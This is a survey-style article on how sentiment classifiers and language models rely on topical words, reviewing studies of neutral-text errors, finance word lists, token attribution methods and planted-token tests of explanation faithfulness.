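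The labels may also be wrong. Barnes and colleagues trained BERT and three other classifiers on six datasets and examined the roughly 1,100 test sentences that all four got wrong. They marked 214 of these as expressing no sentiment. In the original data, 47% of the 214 were labelled neutral, 38% positive and 15% negative. So for more than half of them, the classifiers may only have failed to match a doubtful label. If training data contain similar labels, a classifier that calls the "criminals" sentence negative could have learned to do so from those labels.

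*Revisiting subword tokenization* (2024) reports attribution scores on neutral input for parts of words instead of topical nouns. It examines how language models judge the sentiment of single words with negative prefixes or suffixes, such as "un-". The models classified too many of these words as negative, and integrated gradients gave high scores to the prefixes and suffixes. The paper suggests that this could be the main reason for poor results on neutral words, but also describes the effect as not significant, since the models could usually combine the pieces of a word correctly.

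### Five language models on 20,000 neutral texts

*To Labor is Not to Suffer* (Chen, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of the idea that topical words cause errors on neutral text. In one example, GPT-3.5 labelled "I'm surprised that it will be Monday tomorrow" as negative, and its generated explanation was that the speaker was not looking forward to the start of the work or school week. That explanation does not measure what influenced the label, and "surprised" may have mattered as much as "Monday".

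Chen and colleagues collected 7,323 neutral tweets from SemEval-2017 and 12,748 neutral texts from GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments labelled for emotions. They asked five language models to answer −1 for negative, 0 for neutral or 1 for positive, using six versions of the prompt. For comparison, they ran a RoBERTa model already fine-tuned on SemEval tweets. The table gives the percentage of neutral texts that each model labelled positive or negative:

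| Model | SemEval: called positive | SemEval: called negative | SemEval: total | GoEmotions: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 14.3 | 13.0 | 27.3 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 29.1 | 33.3 | 62.5 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.2 | 26.5 | 75.7 | 78.1 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 39.6 | 39.1 | 78.7 | 91.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.5 | 21.9 | 85.4 | 75.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.7 | 35.5 | 90.2 | 86.2 |

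Random guessing among the three labels would be wrong about 66.7% of the time. Four of the five language models had higher error rates than that on SemEval, and all five did on GoEmotions, so they must have been biased against the neutral label.

Changing the prompt made little difference, with a standard deviation of between 4 and 6.4 percentage points across the six versions. However, none of the versions explained what the annotators had counted as neutral. RoBERTa had learned that from thousands of examples, which probably accounts for part of its advantage. On GoEmotions, its error rate doubled to 57.2%, whereas a BERT model trained on that dataset missed only 21% of the neutral texts.

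Two details in the paper don't fit together. Chen and colleagues write that all five language models leaned towards positive on SemEval, but GPT-4 Turbo called slightly more of the tweets negative. They also report a preliminary test on 3,000 SemEval texts in which Llama 3 had an F1 score of 0.59 on the neutral class. F1 combines recall R, the share of neutral texts that the model recognises, with precision P, the share of its "neutral" answers that are right:

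F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An F1 of 0.59 requires a recall of at least 0.42, even with perfect precision, so the error rate can be at most 58%. In the main test, Llama 3.1's error rate is 75.7%. The model version, sample or prompt may have differed, but the gap suggests that the exact rates are less stable than the small spread across prompts implies.

### Work, money and death

To find out whether particular subjects went with these errors, Chen and colleagues used LIWC2015, a program that sorts words into categories such as work, money and death. For each category, they calculated what percentage of a text's words belonged to it and grouped texts with similar percentages. They then assigned each group's error rate to every text in it and correlated the rates with the percentages. Positive and negative errors had separate correlations, which makes 12 per category for the six models. The table shows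 how many were significant and how large the strongest one was, ignoring its sign:

| Category | SemEval: significant | SemEval: strongest | GoEmotions: significant | GoEmotions: strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 5 of 12 | 0.34 | 9 of 12 | 0.77 |
| Money | 4 of 12 | 0.50 | 6 of 12 | 0.76 |
| Death | 7 of 12 | 0.71 | 5 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Leisure | 10 of 12 | 0.78 | 11 of 12 | 0.86 |

DeepSeek called neutral comments negative more often as the share of work words rose, with a correlation of 0.77. Gemma called neutral tweets positive more often as the share of leisure words rose, with a correlation of 0.74. As the share of family words rose, both Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 Turbo called neutral text positive more often and negative less often. These patterns match common associations with work, leisure and family, but others were inconsistent. As the share of religious words rose, Gemma called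 neutral text negative less often on GoEmotions (−0.58) but more often on SemEval (0.34).

Giving every text its group's error rate removes the variation within groups, which makes the correlations look stronger than the evidence for single texts. A correlation of 0.77 doesn't mean that work words predict individual errors that well. The percentages also depend on text length. One work word makes up 20% of a five-word comment but 4% of a 25-word one, so texts with high percentages tend to be short, and short texts may be harder to classify for other reasons. That could explain why DeepSeek's errors correlated with nearly every category.

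Chen and colleagues acknowledge that correlations don't show that the words caused the errors. They argue that pre-training is the likely source, partly because GPT-4 Turbo showed no clear improvement over GPT-3.5 Turbo in the correlations. They did not change the words in any text or compute token scores, so they can't confirm that "work" or "Monday" caused a given error.

### Newer models

Those five models date from 2023 and 2024. Results from 2026 are mixed, partly because "neutral" means different things in different datasets.

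In *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?*, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) tested models on Turkish shopping reviews. Qwen3 32B recognised 31.2% of the neutral reviews and Llama 3.1 8B only 16.0%. Llama labelled 70.1% of the neutral reviews positive. The best fine-tuned model, a Turkish BERT, recognised 60.8%. When the neutral reviews were left out, Qwen3's accuracy rose from 77.3% to 90.8%, about the same as the fine-tuned model's 90.4%, so a two-class test would not have shown Qwen3's weakness on neutral reviews. However, the paper's example of a neutral review describes a garment as tight and of average quality. That is a lukewarm opinion, so a model could misclassify it without relying on a topical word.

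Stronger models did much better on Nepali. In *NEPSEE*, Baral, Nepal and Basnet (2026) gave sentences from politicians' and journalists' tweets to Claude Opus 5.5 and two Gemini models. The prompt repeated the annotators' instructions to judge the sentiment the writer expresses, not the event. The three models' F1 scores, averaged over the three classes, ranged from 0.882 to 0.896. Even with perfect scores on positive and negative sentences, a model would need an F1 of about 0.65 on neutral ones to average 0.882, which requires a recall of at least 48%. GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the language models on SemEval in Chen and colleagues' test, had a recall of 37.5%.

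The improvement could come from the models, the clearer instructions or the choice of sentences. Baral and colleagues removed 1,704 sentences on which their two annotators disagreed. In most of these, only one annotator had chosen neutral. Among the sentences that both labeled for sentiment, one annotator chose neutral for 45.0% and the other for 29.5%. Some of a model's measured errors on neutral text therefore depend on whose labels the test uses.

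Some classifiers make the opposite mistake and label too many texts neutral. In *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026), a RoBERTa classifier labelled 89 of 279 app reviews neutral, while people labelled only 41 neutral. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026) reports that language models overused "neutral" for Bengali social media posts, even when the posts contained signs of sentiment. Sentiment classifiers therefore don't all favour positive or negative labels over neutral, and a model can overuse "neutral" overall while still assigning too much sentiment to particular words.

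*Sentiment analysis for software engineering* (2026) categorizes the errors that several models shared on programmers' comments. Differences in how annotators perceived emotion accounted for 60.29% of them. Another 22.06% involved "polar facts", which describe something good or bad in a neutral tone, such as "this doesn't work". Single emotional words might explain some errors on neutral sentences, such as those that report someone else's feelings, but the category containing these errors made up only 4.41%. Programmers' comments are a special case, but the breakdown suggests that shortcuts don't explain every error.

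### Business terms on a list of negative words

The same kind of error can arise without any training, when people write the list of negative words themselves. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, studied 50,115 annual reports that American companies filed between 1994 and 2008. Finance researchers commonly measured the tone of such texts by counting words from a general list of negative words developed at Harvard for psychology and sociology. Because this method only counts words, anyone can calculate each word's exact contribution to the result.

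Loughran and McDonald found that 73.8% of the negative count came from words that are not usually negative in finance. "Tax" accounted for 4.83% and "costs" for 4.61%. The list also included "vice", which mostly appears in "vice-president" in financial reports. CFA Institute's *The Use of Word Lists in Textual Analysis* (2015) summarises a follow-up study that found similar problems in the word lists of Diction, another general-purpose program, which also include "vice".

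Words like "tax" appear in nearly every report, so they mostly add noise. Words tied to one industry are a bigger problem because they make whole groups of companies look pessimistic. "Mine" was the most common "negative" word in reports from coal and precious-metal companies, and it made up over 25% of the negative count in the 1999 report of Coeur d'Alene Mines. "Cancer" ranked tenth among "negative" words in drug companies' reports. A researcher who linked these counts to share prices could mistake a difference between industries for an effect of tone.

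Loughran and McDonald therefore wrote a list of 2,337 words that are usually negative in finance. They compared both lists with share returns, minus the market return, over the four days from each filing. Returns were lower for reports with more words from the new list, but showed no pattern with the Harvard list. The difference is small, with correlations of −0.021 for the new list and −0.004 for the Harvard list.

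They also tried keeping the Harvard list and giving less weight to common words. If a word occurs tf times in a report, df of the N reports contain it, and a is the report's average word count, its weight is

w = [(1 + log tf) / (1 + log a)] × log(N / df).

With this weighting, the two lists generally produced similar results. The last factor is 0.11 for a word found in 90% of reports but 3.0 for one found in 5%, so the formula nearly eliminates the effect of words like "tax". It does much less to limit the effect of a word like "mine" if that word is frequent in one industry and rare elsewhere. "Criminals" would be a similar case in a collection of film reviews, since most reviews don't use the word but reviews of crime films often do.

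## Topical words credited by classifiers trained on real reviews

A neural classifier has no word list like Harvard's to inspect, so researchers must search for the topical words that influence it. They have found actors' names, kitchen brands and restaurant food. Most of these searches show only that a word gets a high score, which is weaker evidence than showing that it changes the predicted label.

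### Words that mislead a classifier in one sentence

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, looked for words that made a classifier do worse. They trained three recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, to sort the Stanford Sentiment Treebank into five classes from very negative to very positive. Then they erased single words. If L is the logistic loss on a sentence, a word's score is the average of

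(L without the word − L with the word) / L with the word

over the test sentences that contain it. The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, but the published scores follow this version. A negative score means that the network does better without the word. At −0.9, for example, erasing the word cuts the loss by 90%, which could raise the probability of the correct label from 0.10 to 0.79.

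Most of the misleading words were sentiment words that did not express the reviewer's opinion of the film, such as "happy" in "happy ending" and "skip" in "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", which is a recommendation. But the list for the most accurate network also contains a few topical words. The closest to "criminals" is "dahmer", the surname of a serial killer, in "renner's performance as dahmer is unforgettable, deeply absorbing". Erasing the name cut that network's loss by 72% and a second network's by 70%. "Squalor" had a similar effect in a sentence that called a film mesmerizing.

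Each of these cases is a single sentence from the extreme end of the rankings. The method detects a shortcut only when the shortcut pushes the classifier away from the correct label. In a harsh review of a film about Dahmer, his name would support the correct label, so it would get a positive score and look like useful evidence.

Attribution scores can single out a topical word even when the classifier labels the review correctly. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) reports scores for a few negative film reviews. In one, the reviewer blames "this terrible flick" on its director, Martin Campbell, and one method gave its highest score, 0.578, to "director" rather than to "terrible" or "blame". The classifier may therefore rely on "director", but the score doesn't show whether the label would change without it.

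### From sentence scores to a list of suspects

Nobody can read thousands of scored sentences, so most searches combine all of a word's scores into one number. The choice of number largely determines which words reach the top of the list, as four constructed cases show:

| Word | Scores | Total | Mean | Mean ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | −0.02 in 10,000 texts | −200 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
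| "criminals" | −1.9 in 20 texts, −0.1 in 60 | −44 | −0.55 | 0.55 |
| "unpredictable" | +1.5 in 20 texts, −1.5 in 20 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| "harpsichord" | −3.0 in one text | −3 | −3.0 | 3.0 |

Ranking words by total score puts "the" first only because it is common, while ranking them by mean score puts "harpsichord" first because of one text. Ignoring the signs of the scores moves "unpredictable" up the list, since it can be praise for a thriller and a complaint about a car, but the list then no longer shows whether a word makes the prediction more positive or more negative. No column shows that "criminals" matters a great deal in 20 texts and hardly at all in the other 60, so a developer who wants to know that has to keep the individual scores.

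Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, count how often a token ranks among the most important in its text, instead of combining its scores. This avoids choosing a cut-off for the scores. But the top word in a text where every score is close to zero counts as much as a word with a score of −1.9.

A word can have a very high average score without deciding any prediction. For Li and colleagues' most accurate network, "masterpiece" had a score of 104. A drop in the probability of the correct label from 0.999 to 0.90 would be enough to produce that score, and it wouldn't change the predicted label.

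Averaging also discards the context. Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, found that RoBERTa's highest scores on tweets often went to user names, numbers and abbreviations. Their method flags the highest-scoring quarter of tokens in each text, and the flagged tokens differed from one example to the next. The same rule would often flag sentiment words such as "excellent" too.

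They also tested whether averaged scores could warn that a classifier would do badly on a new kind of text. Using film, product and hotel reviews and tweets, they compared the average integrated gradients scores for 12 pairs of datasets with the difference in F1 between the datasets in each pair. The correlations in three versions of the test were 0.21, 0.007 and 0.04. One version included only words that both datasets shared. These were mostly general sentiment words such as "great", whose scores were stable, and the restriction removed the words that were likely to hurt performance on new text. Twelve pairs are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the results don't support using such averages as a warning.

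### Matching similar sentences

Any list of high-scoring words will contain both "Spielberg" and "enjoyable", so something has to separate them. Wang and Culotta did this for their word-count classifier, where each word has a single weight and no averaging is needed. For each sentence *s* that contained a heavily weighted word, they looked for the most similar sentence *s\** without it and compared the labels:

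τ_w = (1/N) Σ (y_s − y_s\*)

Here y is +1 for a positive sentence and −1 for a negative one, and N is the number of sentences containing the word. Similarity is measured by comparing the BERT vectors of up to five words on either side. A positive sentence with "under the direction of spielberg" matched another positive one with "under the direction of kevin", which adds 1 − 1 = 0 to the sum. A positive sentence with "It's refreshing to see a movie that" matched a negative one with "it's rare to see a movie that", which adds 1 − (−1) = 2.

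How well this works depends on the matches. If "criminals" occurs in 60 negative and 20 positive sentences, its average label is −0.5. If the matches are equally harsh reviews of other crime films, their average is also −0.5 and τ is 0, which correctly suggests that the word made no difference. If the matches are no better than random sentences from a balanced corpus, their average is 0 and τ is −0.5, which only reproduces the original correlation. The match for "refreshing" shows another weakness. "Rare" is not a criticism, so the negative label must come from a part of the sentence that the comparison left out.

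Wang and Culotta therefore used τ as only one of several clues. The others included the word's weight in the original classifier and the similarity of its matches, since close matches tended to indicate a genuine word. They labelled between 200 and 300 words by hand for each of the two review datasets and trained a second classifier to tell the spurious words from the genuine ones. Its AUC is the probability that it ranks a random spurious word as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is guessing:

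| Reviews | Words labelled spurious | Words labelled genuine | AUC | AUC when trained on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentences | 90 | 174 | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Kindle book sentences | 119 | 100 | 0.657 | 0.699 |

On two datasets of toxic comments and tweets, the AUC was 0.823 and 0.686. Both are well above chance, but a developer would still have many errors to correct by hand. The words the classifier scored as most suspicious included "russian", "animated" and "benigni" (the surname of an Italian actor and director) in the film sentences, and "boy" and "girl" in the Kindle sentences.

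Wang and Culotta removed the suspicious words from the sentiment classifier, starting with the most suspicious. They measured the effect on a minority group of sentences whose sentiment was the opposite of what a spurious word predicted, such as negative sentences with "spielberg" and positive ones with "seagal". The AUC on this group rose by up to 20% for films and 30% for Kindle books. It fell by about 20% in the majority group, where the same words had predicted the sentiment correctly. The majority group was larger, so performance on the two groups combined gradually declined.

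This is good evidence that the weights of such words affect predictions, at least in a classifier that only counts words. But the groups depend on human labels. Two annotators agreed on 96% of the words, which suggests that the distinction is usually clear to a native reader, though both could make the same mistake. The distinction also varies with the subject. For example, "typo" is a real complaint in a Kindle review, but it was missing from the sentiment lexicon Wang and Culotta used for comparison.

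### Comparing datasets

In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) tried to find spurious words without labelling any first. They expected "great" to be important in reviews of anything, but "Spielberg" only in film reviews. They fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 and ran it on both SST-2 and Yelp restaurant reviews. They also took a model trained on Amazon kitchen reviews and ran it on both kitchen and electronics reviews.

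The procedure has three steps. It begins with BERT's attention weights, which control how much each token contributes to the vector that the final step reads. Wang and colleagues multiply each weight by the probability of the predicted label, add a minus sign if that label is negative, and average the results for each word. After dividing by the total for the vocabulary, they have a share I, which they adjust for the number of occurrences c:

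adjusted score = log I − λ / log(1 + c)

The last term keeps words like "harpsichord" off the list. With λ = 8, a word that occurs once would need a share about 17,000 times that of a word that occurs 80 times to get the same adjusted score. The top 50 words at λ = 4 and λ = 10 had only 28 in common, although Wang and colleagues consider the method fairly insensitive to λ.

In the second step they rescale each dataset's scores to a 0–1 range, subtract one set from the other, and keep the words with the largest differences. The resulting list still includes genuine sentiment words that are specific to one subject, such as "delicious". So in the last step they replace each word with synonyms and drop it if the classifier's accuracy hardly changes. In one kitchen review, for instance, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive.

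Crowdworkers then saw each word in several sentences and judged whether it determined the sentiment in most of them. The table shows the share of the top 50 words for which they said no, which Wang and colleagues call precision:

| Dataset searched | Attention scores only | After comparing datasets | After replacing synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp | 18% | 30% | 56% |
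| Amazon kitchen | 78% | 100% | 100% |

Using integrated gradients instead of attention gave almost the same final precision, 34% for SST-2 and 60% for Yelp. The confirmed words included "burgers", "bartenders" and "patio" for restaurants, and "utensils", "Cuisinart" and "Pyrex" for kitchens. The film words were a stranger mixture, including "sitcom", "seal" and "recycled". Three people judged each word and their agreement was good, but "recycled" is questionable because a critic who calls a plot recycled is surely complaining. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the judgement can be subjective and depend on context.

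The 100% for kitchen reviews reflects people's judgement that words such as "utensils" aren't opinions, and doesn't show that BERT treats them as opinions. The plus or minus sign in the first step comes from the predicted label of the whole review, so a brand that mostly appears in favourable reviews gets a positive score even if other words produced the label. When Wang and colleagues masked the confirmed words in the test reviews that contained them, accuracy only moved from 99.15% to 99.21%. This shows that a word can top the list without having much effect on accuracy, but it doesn't rule out some reliance on brand names, because those reviews presumably had plenty of other evidence.

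The synonym step could also discard words it is meant to find. As the experiments on countries and cities showed, a classifier can extend a shortcut to related words. If it treats both "criminals" and "gangsters" as negative, exchanging them won't affect its accuracy, so the procedure will judge "criminals" to be genuine and remove it from the list. The procedure could also keep a genuine word on the list, because a replacement can produce odd grammar. In the edited kitchen review, the reviewer hopes that a container will "keep loaf I made fresh".

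### When a written rating outweighs the review

The best-documented shortcut in real film reviews is the numerical rating that many IMDB reviewers write into their text, rather than a topical word. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, found this while using a language model to find small edits that reverse a classifier's prediction. Their RoBERTa classifier was 95.9% accurate on IMDB. One review praised a film's "outstanding acting abilities" and ended with "7/10". Changing only the 7 to a 4 made the classifier label the review negative.

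To see whether this was typical, they took the 902 reviews, out of 5,000, in which editing at most 5% of the words was enough to reverse the prediction. They then ranked tokens by how much more often the edits removed or inserted them than their ordinary frequency would suggest. Of the five tokens removed most disproportionately to make a review negative, four were ratings ("10/10", "8/10", "7/10" and "9") and the fifth was "enjoyable". Their lists for the two directions contain 20 tokens, none of them topical. That is weak evidence against topical shortcuts, because the search had to find only one small edit that reversed each prediction, and changing a rating or a sentiment word would usually be enough.

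To measure the effect of ratings directly, Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained BERT on 5,000 IMDB reviews and tested it on 100 that contained a rating. Deleting the rating changed the predicted label in 9% of the test reviews. Replacing it with 10 minus the original rating changed the label in 34%, and replacing it with 1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative ones changed the label in 38%. So an altered rating could override the rest of the review in about a third of cases.

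These reviews also test how much a high token score means. A number from 1 to 10 was among the five most important tokens in 78% of the reviews with integrated gradients and 64% with plain gradients, compared with 1.7% for random selection. The scores therefore correctly identified the rating as an influence on the classifier, but a high score often did not mean that changing the rating would change the label. Even the most contradictory rating changed the label in only 38% of the reviews.

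A method that also used the training data did even better. For each test review, it compared the most and least similar training reviews to find words that distinguished the two groups. These words included a rating in 99% of cases. Pezeshkpour and colleagues caution that their approach depends on having suitable test texts. Here they chose reviews with ratings because other researchers had already identified the problem.

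Token scores also describe ratings crudely. For a review ending in "Rating: 4/10", *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* reports a score of 0.869 for the token "10", not for "4". On its own, "10" would suggest the highest praise, so the score doesn't show how the classifier combined the two numbers.

Whether the rating is a shortcut depends on what the label records. Pezeshkpour and colleagues treat it as one because they assume the task is to infer sentiment from the prose. But the IMDB labels are based on the reviewers' ratings, so the glowing review that now ends in "4/10" really is negative, and the classifier is right. It would be wrong only if the label were meant to record what the rest of the review expresses. "Criminals" is different, because writing that word does not give the film a low rating.

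### Searches without human judges

In *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023) applied Geirhos and colleagues' definition of a shortcut directly to a RoBERTa model trained on tweets, rather than asking people which words are spurious. Amazon reviews served as the unfamiliar data. For each of 1,000 tweets, they masked the tokens one by one, starting with those with the lowest integrated-gradients scores, until the predicted label changed. The tokens still visible just before the change became a candidate pattern.

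A candidate pattern counted as a shortcut if it met three conditions. The model had to give the pattern's label to more than half of the Amazon reviews that contained it. When the model gave that label to tweets with the pattern, it had to be right more than 70% of the time. The model's F1 also had to be lower on Amazon reviews with the pattern than on Amazon reviews in general.

Almost all the resulting patterns were sentiment words. For example, the model labelled 97.5% of the Amazon reviews containing "worst" as negative, and its F1 on them was 25.4 points below its overall F1 of 60.3. Haraguchi and colleagues attribute such errors to neutral reviews that mix praise and complaint, where the model relies on one opinion and ignores the other. On this account, "worst" is real but insufficient evidence, much as Joshi and colleagues argued about "not".

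The model may have had topical shortcuts that the search missed, because a second dataset can only expose topical words that occur in it often enough. The search ignored any pattern found in fewer than 100 Amazon reviews, and product reviews seldom mention the people and events that tweets discuss.

The most recent search of this kind also found no topical shortcuts. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model read unlabelled texts and propose surface patterns, each written as a short computer test. They kept the patterns that correlated with a label in two separate samples, then edited the texts to check whether the classifier depended on those patterns. The search produced ten patterns for BERT trained on SST-2 and ten for BERT trained on IMDB. In both datasets, texts that matched a pattern had the associated label more than 80% of the time on average. Five of the SST-2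 patterns and eight of the IMDB patterns were common enough to test. None of these had a significant effect, and the average change in probability was below one percentage point.

Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because the patterns consisted of sentiment words. Their edits had to preserve the meaning, so an edited text would express the same opinion in other words, and BERT should give it the same label. The zero is therefore weak evidence about "Spielberg" or "criminals", and it comes from a single training run. Ravuru and Srivastava also list topic bias among the problems that their patterns cannot capture. A test for one word would be easy to write, but the language model would have to propose it.

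The same procedure did find topical words in a related task. In a large collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, six of the ten patterns contained words for demographic groups, and removing the patterns changed the predictions of both BERT and RoBERTa. The edits often removed several patterns together, so the effect of each one is uncertain. Ravuru and Srivastava also listed the ten single words most strongly associated with the labels, and all ten were insults. A similar list for film reviews would probably be filled with words like "boring" and "dreadful", so a developer who checked only that list would miss topical words like "criminals".

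## Planted shortcuts: whether token scores find the responsible word

In the BERT example from Bastings and colleagues, the gradient norm ranked the name "eastwood" first, integrated gradients ranked it in the middle, and gradient times input and LIME ranked it last. (A blog post by Filippova and Ebert, who co-wrote the paper, gives LIME's score as mid-range too.) These rankings can't all reliably show whether the name mattered, and nobody can tell which one does, because nobody knows how the model arrived at its label.

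The same problem affects scores that look sensible. A method may highlight "boring" in a harsh review because it tends to highlight adjectives, even though the classifier relied on "criminals". Most readers would still accept the explanation.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process behind the prediction, which for token scores means how well they reflect what the classifier used. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. They argue that people can't judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need one. They also reject judging faithfulness by comparison with words that annotators have marked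 as important. This comparison would be especially misleading for a classifier with a shortcut, because a faithful explanation should highlight words that seem irrelevant to people.

In practice, how well token scores agree with people can be almost unrelated to how faithful they are. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compared token scores from three language models with the words that people had marked as decisive in the same texts. They also measured the scores' faithfulness, using a method described below. For every model, the correlation between agreement and faithfulness was between −0.04 and 0.04. With about 400 texts per model, they could have missed a weak correlation, but not a strong one.

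Jacovi and Goldberg also object to judging explanations as either faithful or unfaithful. Every explanation simplifies the model, so a critic can always find an input for which the explanation is wrong. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of text. To measure that directly, researchers need cases where they already know the right explanation.

Arras and colleagues created such cases with arithmetic. They trained tiny recurrent networks to add or subtract two numbers hidden in a longer sequence, so only those two positions could matter. Leaving out one input at a time gave the two positions 99.8% of the total score (ignoring signs) for addition but only 25.4% for subtraction, probably because the networks had never seen a sequence with one number missing. Gradient times input did well on both tasks. It did less well in a separate test on film-review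 sentences, which measured how much accuracy fell when the researchers removed the highest-scoring words. On a scale where random removal counts as 0% and removal guided by leave-one-out scores as 100%, it reached 66%. Although that scale favours leave-one-out, the result supports the researchers' view that passing the arithmetic test is necessary but not sufficient.

### Planting a known answer in real reviews

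Bastings and colleagues put the known answer into ordinary datasets. They copy a random text, insert one or two invented tokens, and set the label by a rule that ignores what the text expresses. The altered copies make the dataset 20% larger, so they are a sixth of the result. The researchers used three rules, here with the token names from the blog post:

| Rule | Tokens inserted | Label |
|---|---|---|
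| Single token | "zeroa" or "onea" | Negative for "zeroa", positive for "onea" |
| Token in context | "zeroa" or "onea", plus a third token | The same, but only if the third token is present |
| Ordered pair | Both "zeroa" and "onea" | Negative if "zeroa" comes first, positive if "onea" does |

Under the ordered-pair rule, "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" is labeled negative, but "a charming and zeroa fun movie" keeps its positive label. For both two-token rules, the researchers also put only one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, because the model might otherwise treat any text with an invented token as a special case.

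They then check that the model has learned the rule. They train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data, and test both on texts that all contain the planted tokens. Every model trained on mixed data scored at least 99.7%, while every model trained on the original data scored 50%, no better than chance. The rule ignores the rest of the text, so in a balanced sentiment dataset the opinion expressed contradicts the label about half the time. A model can get those texts right only if the planted tokens override everything else. On unaltered test texts, accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points or less on average, so the models could still classify ordinary reviews.

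Two measures then compare a method's ranking with the known answer. Precision at *k* is the share of the *k* highest-ranked tokens that were planted, where *k* is the number of tokens in the rule. Mean rank is how far down the list a developer has to read, on average, to find all the planted tokens. If "zeroa" ranks first and "onea" ninth, precision is 0.5 and the rank is 9.

### Which methods found the tokens

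Bastings and colleagues tested BERT and an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions. The table gives precision for the single token, the token in context and the ordered pair, in that order. Ranking tokens at random gave a precision of 0.10 or less with the LSTM.

| Method | LSTM, SST-2 | LSTM, IMDB | BERT, SST-2 | BERT, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of the gradient | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.51 | 1.00 / 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.96 |
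| Average of the gradient | 0.28 / 0.23 / 0.28 | 0.25 / 0.27 / 0.20 | 0.41 / 0.44 / 0.42 | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.41 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.35 / 0.81 | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 / 0.87 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.62 / 0.61 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 1.00 / 0.84 / 0.85 | 1.00 / 0.66 / 0.80 | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.77 / 0.71 |

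The gradient norm found the planted tokens almost every time with BERT, but usually found only one token of a pair with the LSTM. Other researchers had considered it unsuitable because it has no sign. Gradient times input did much better with the LSTM than with BERT. With BERT, it missed the single planted token in 71% of SST-2 sentences, although that token completely determined the label and the sentences average about 20 tokens.

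On a third dataset, Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, the norm again scored at least 0.99 with BERT, but with the LSTM it scored only 0.37 on the single-token shortcut. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because some of its connections let information skip layers, but they did not test this.

Methods that did well on the simplest rule did not always do well on the others. With the LSTM on IMDB, gradient times input fell from 1.00 for the single token to 0.35 for the token in context. A developer who tested only the single-token rule would have chosen a method that misses most of a slightly more complicated shortcut.

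Precision also depended on each method's settings. The table shows integrated gradients for BERT with a row of mask tokens as the baseline. With zero vectors instead, precision for the single token in SST-2 fell from 0.71 to 0.29, the same as for gradient times input. With padding tokens, it was 0.79 on SST-2 but 0.28 on IMDB. Scoring the probability instead of the logit, with the mask baseline, cut it to 0.48 on SST-2 and 0.80 on IMDB. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 hardly helped. LIME did better with more altered copies. For the ordered pair in IMDB, its precision on BERT was 0.44 with 100 copies and 0.70 with 1,000.

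When gradient times input and the average of the gradient didn't rank the planted token first, they seem to have given it an extreme score with the wrong sign rather than failed to detect it. For the single token in SST-2, gradient times input ranked the planted token first in 29% of BERT's sentences, yet the mean rank was 17. The token's average rank in the other 71% must therefore have been about 24, which is at or near the bottom of most SST-2 sentences. On IMDB, the average of the gradient ranked the token first in 41% of reviews and about 223rd on average in the rest, in reviews of roughly 240 tokens.

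Something similar may have happened to "eastwood", which ranked first by the norm and last by gradient times input. A developer who uses a signed method on BERT should therefore check both ends of the ranking. The norm avoids this error because it has no sign.

These results come from one training run per model, so they don't show how much precision would vary across repeated runs.

### Similar models with different explanations

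*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021), by Zafar and colleagues, suggests that retraining can change the scores considerably. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each on four datasets, including SST-2 and IMDB. They trained each classifier twice, changing only the random starting values of the layers added on top of the pre-trained network. The two versions gave the same label to between 88% and 98% of test texts.

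For texts that both versions labelled the same way, the researchers compared the top quarter of tokens from each version. They measured overlap as the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one, times 100. One SST-2 sentence describes a film as "a deftly wrought suspense yarn", and both versions of a classifier labelled the sentence positive. The top six tokens for one version were "substance", "rather", "at", "yarn", "coloring" and "movie". For the other they were "heart", "##tly", "suspense", "at", "yarn" and "def", where "def" and "##tly" are pieces of "deftly". Only "at" and "yarn" are on both lists, so the overlap is 2 out of 10, or 20.

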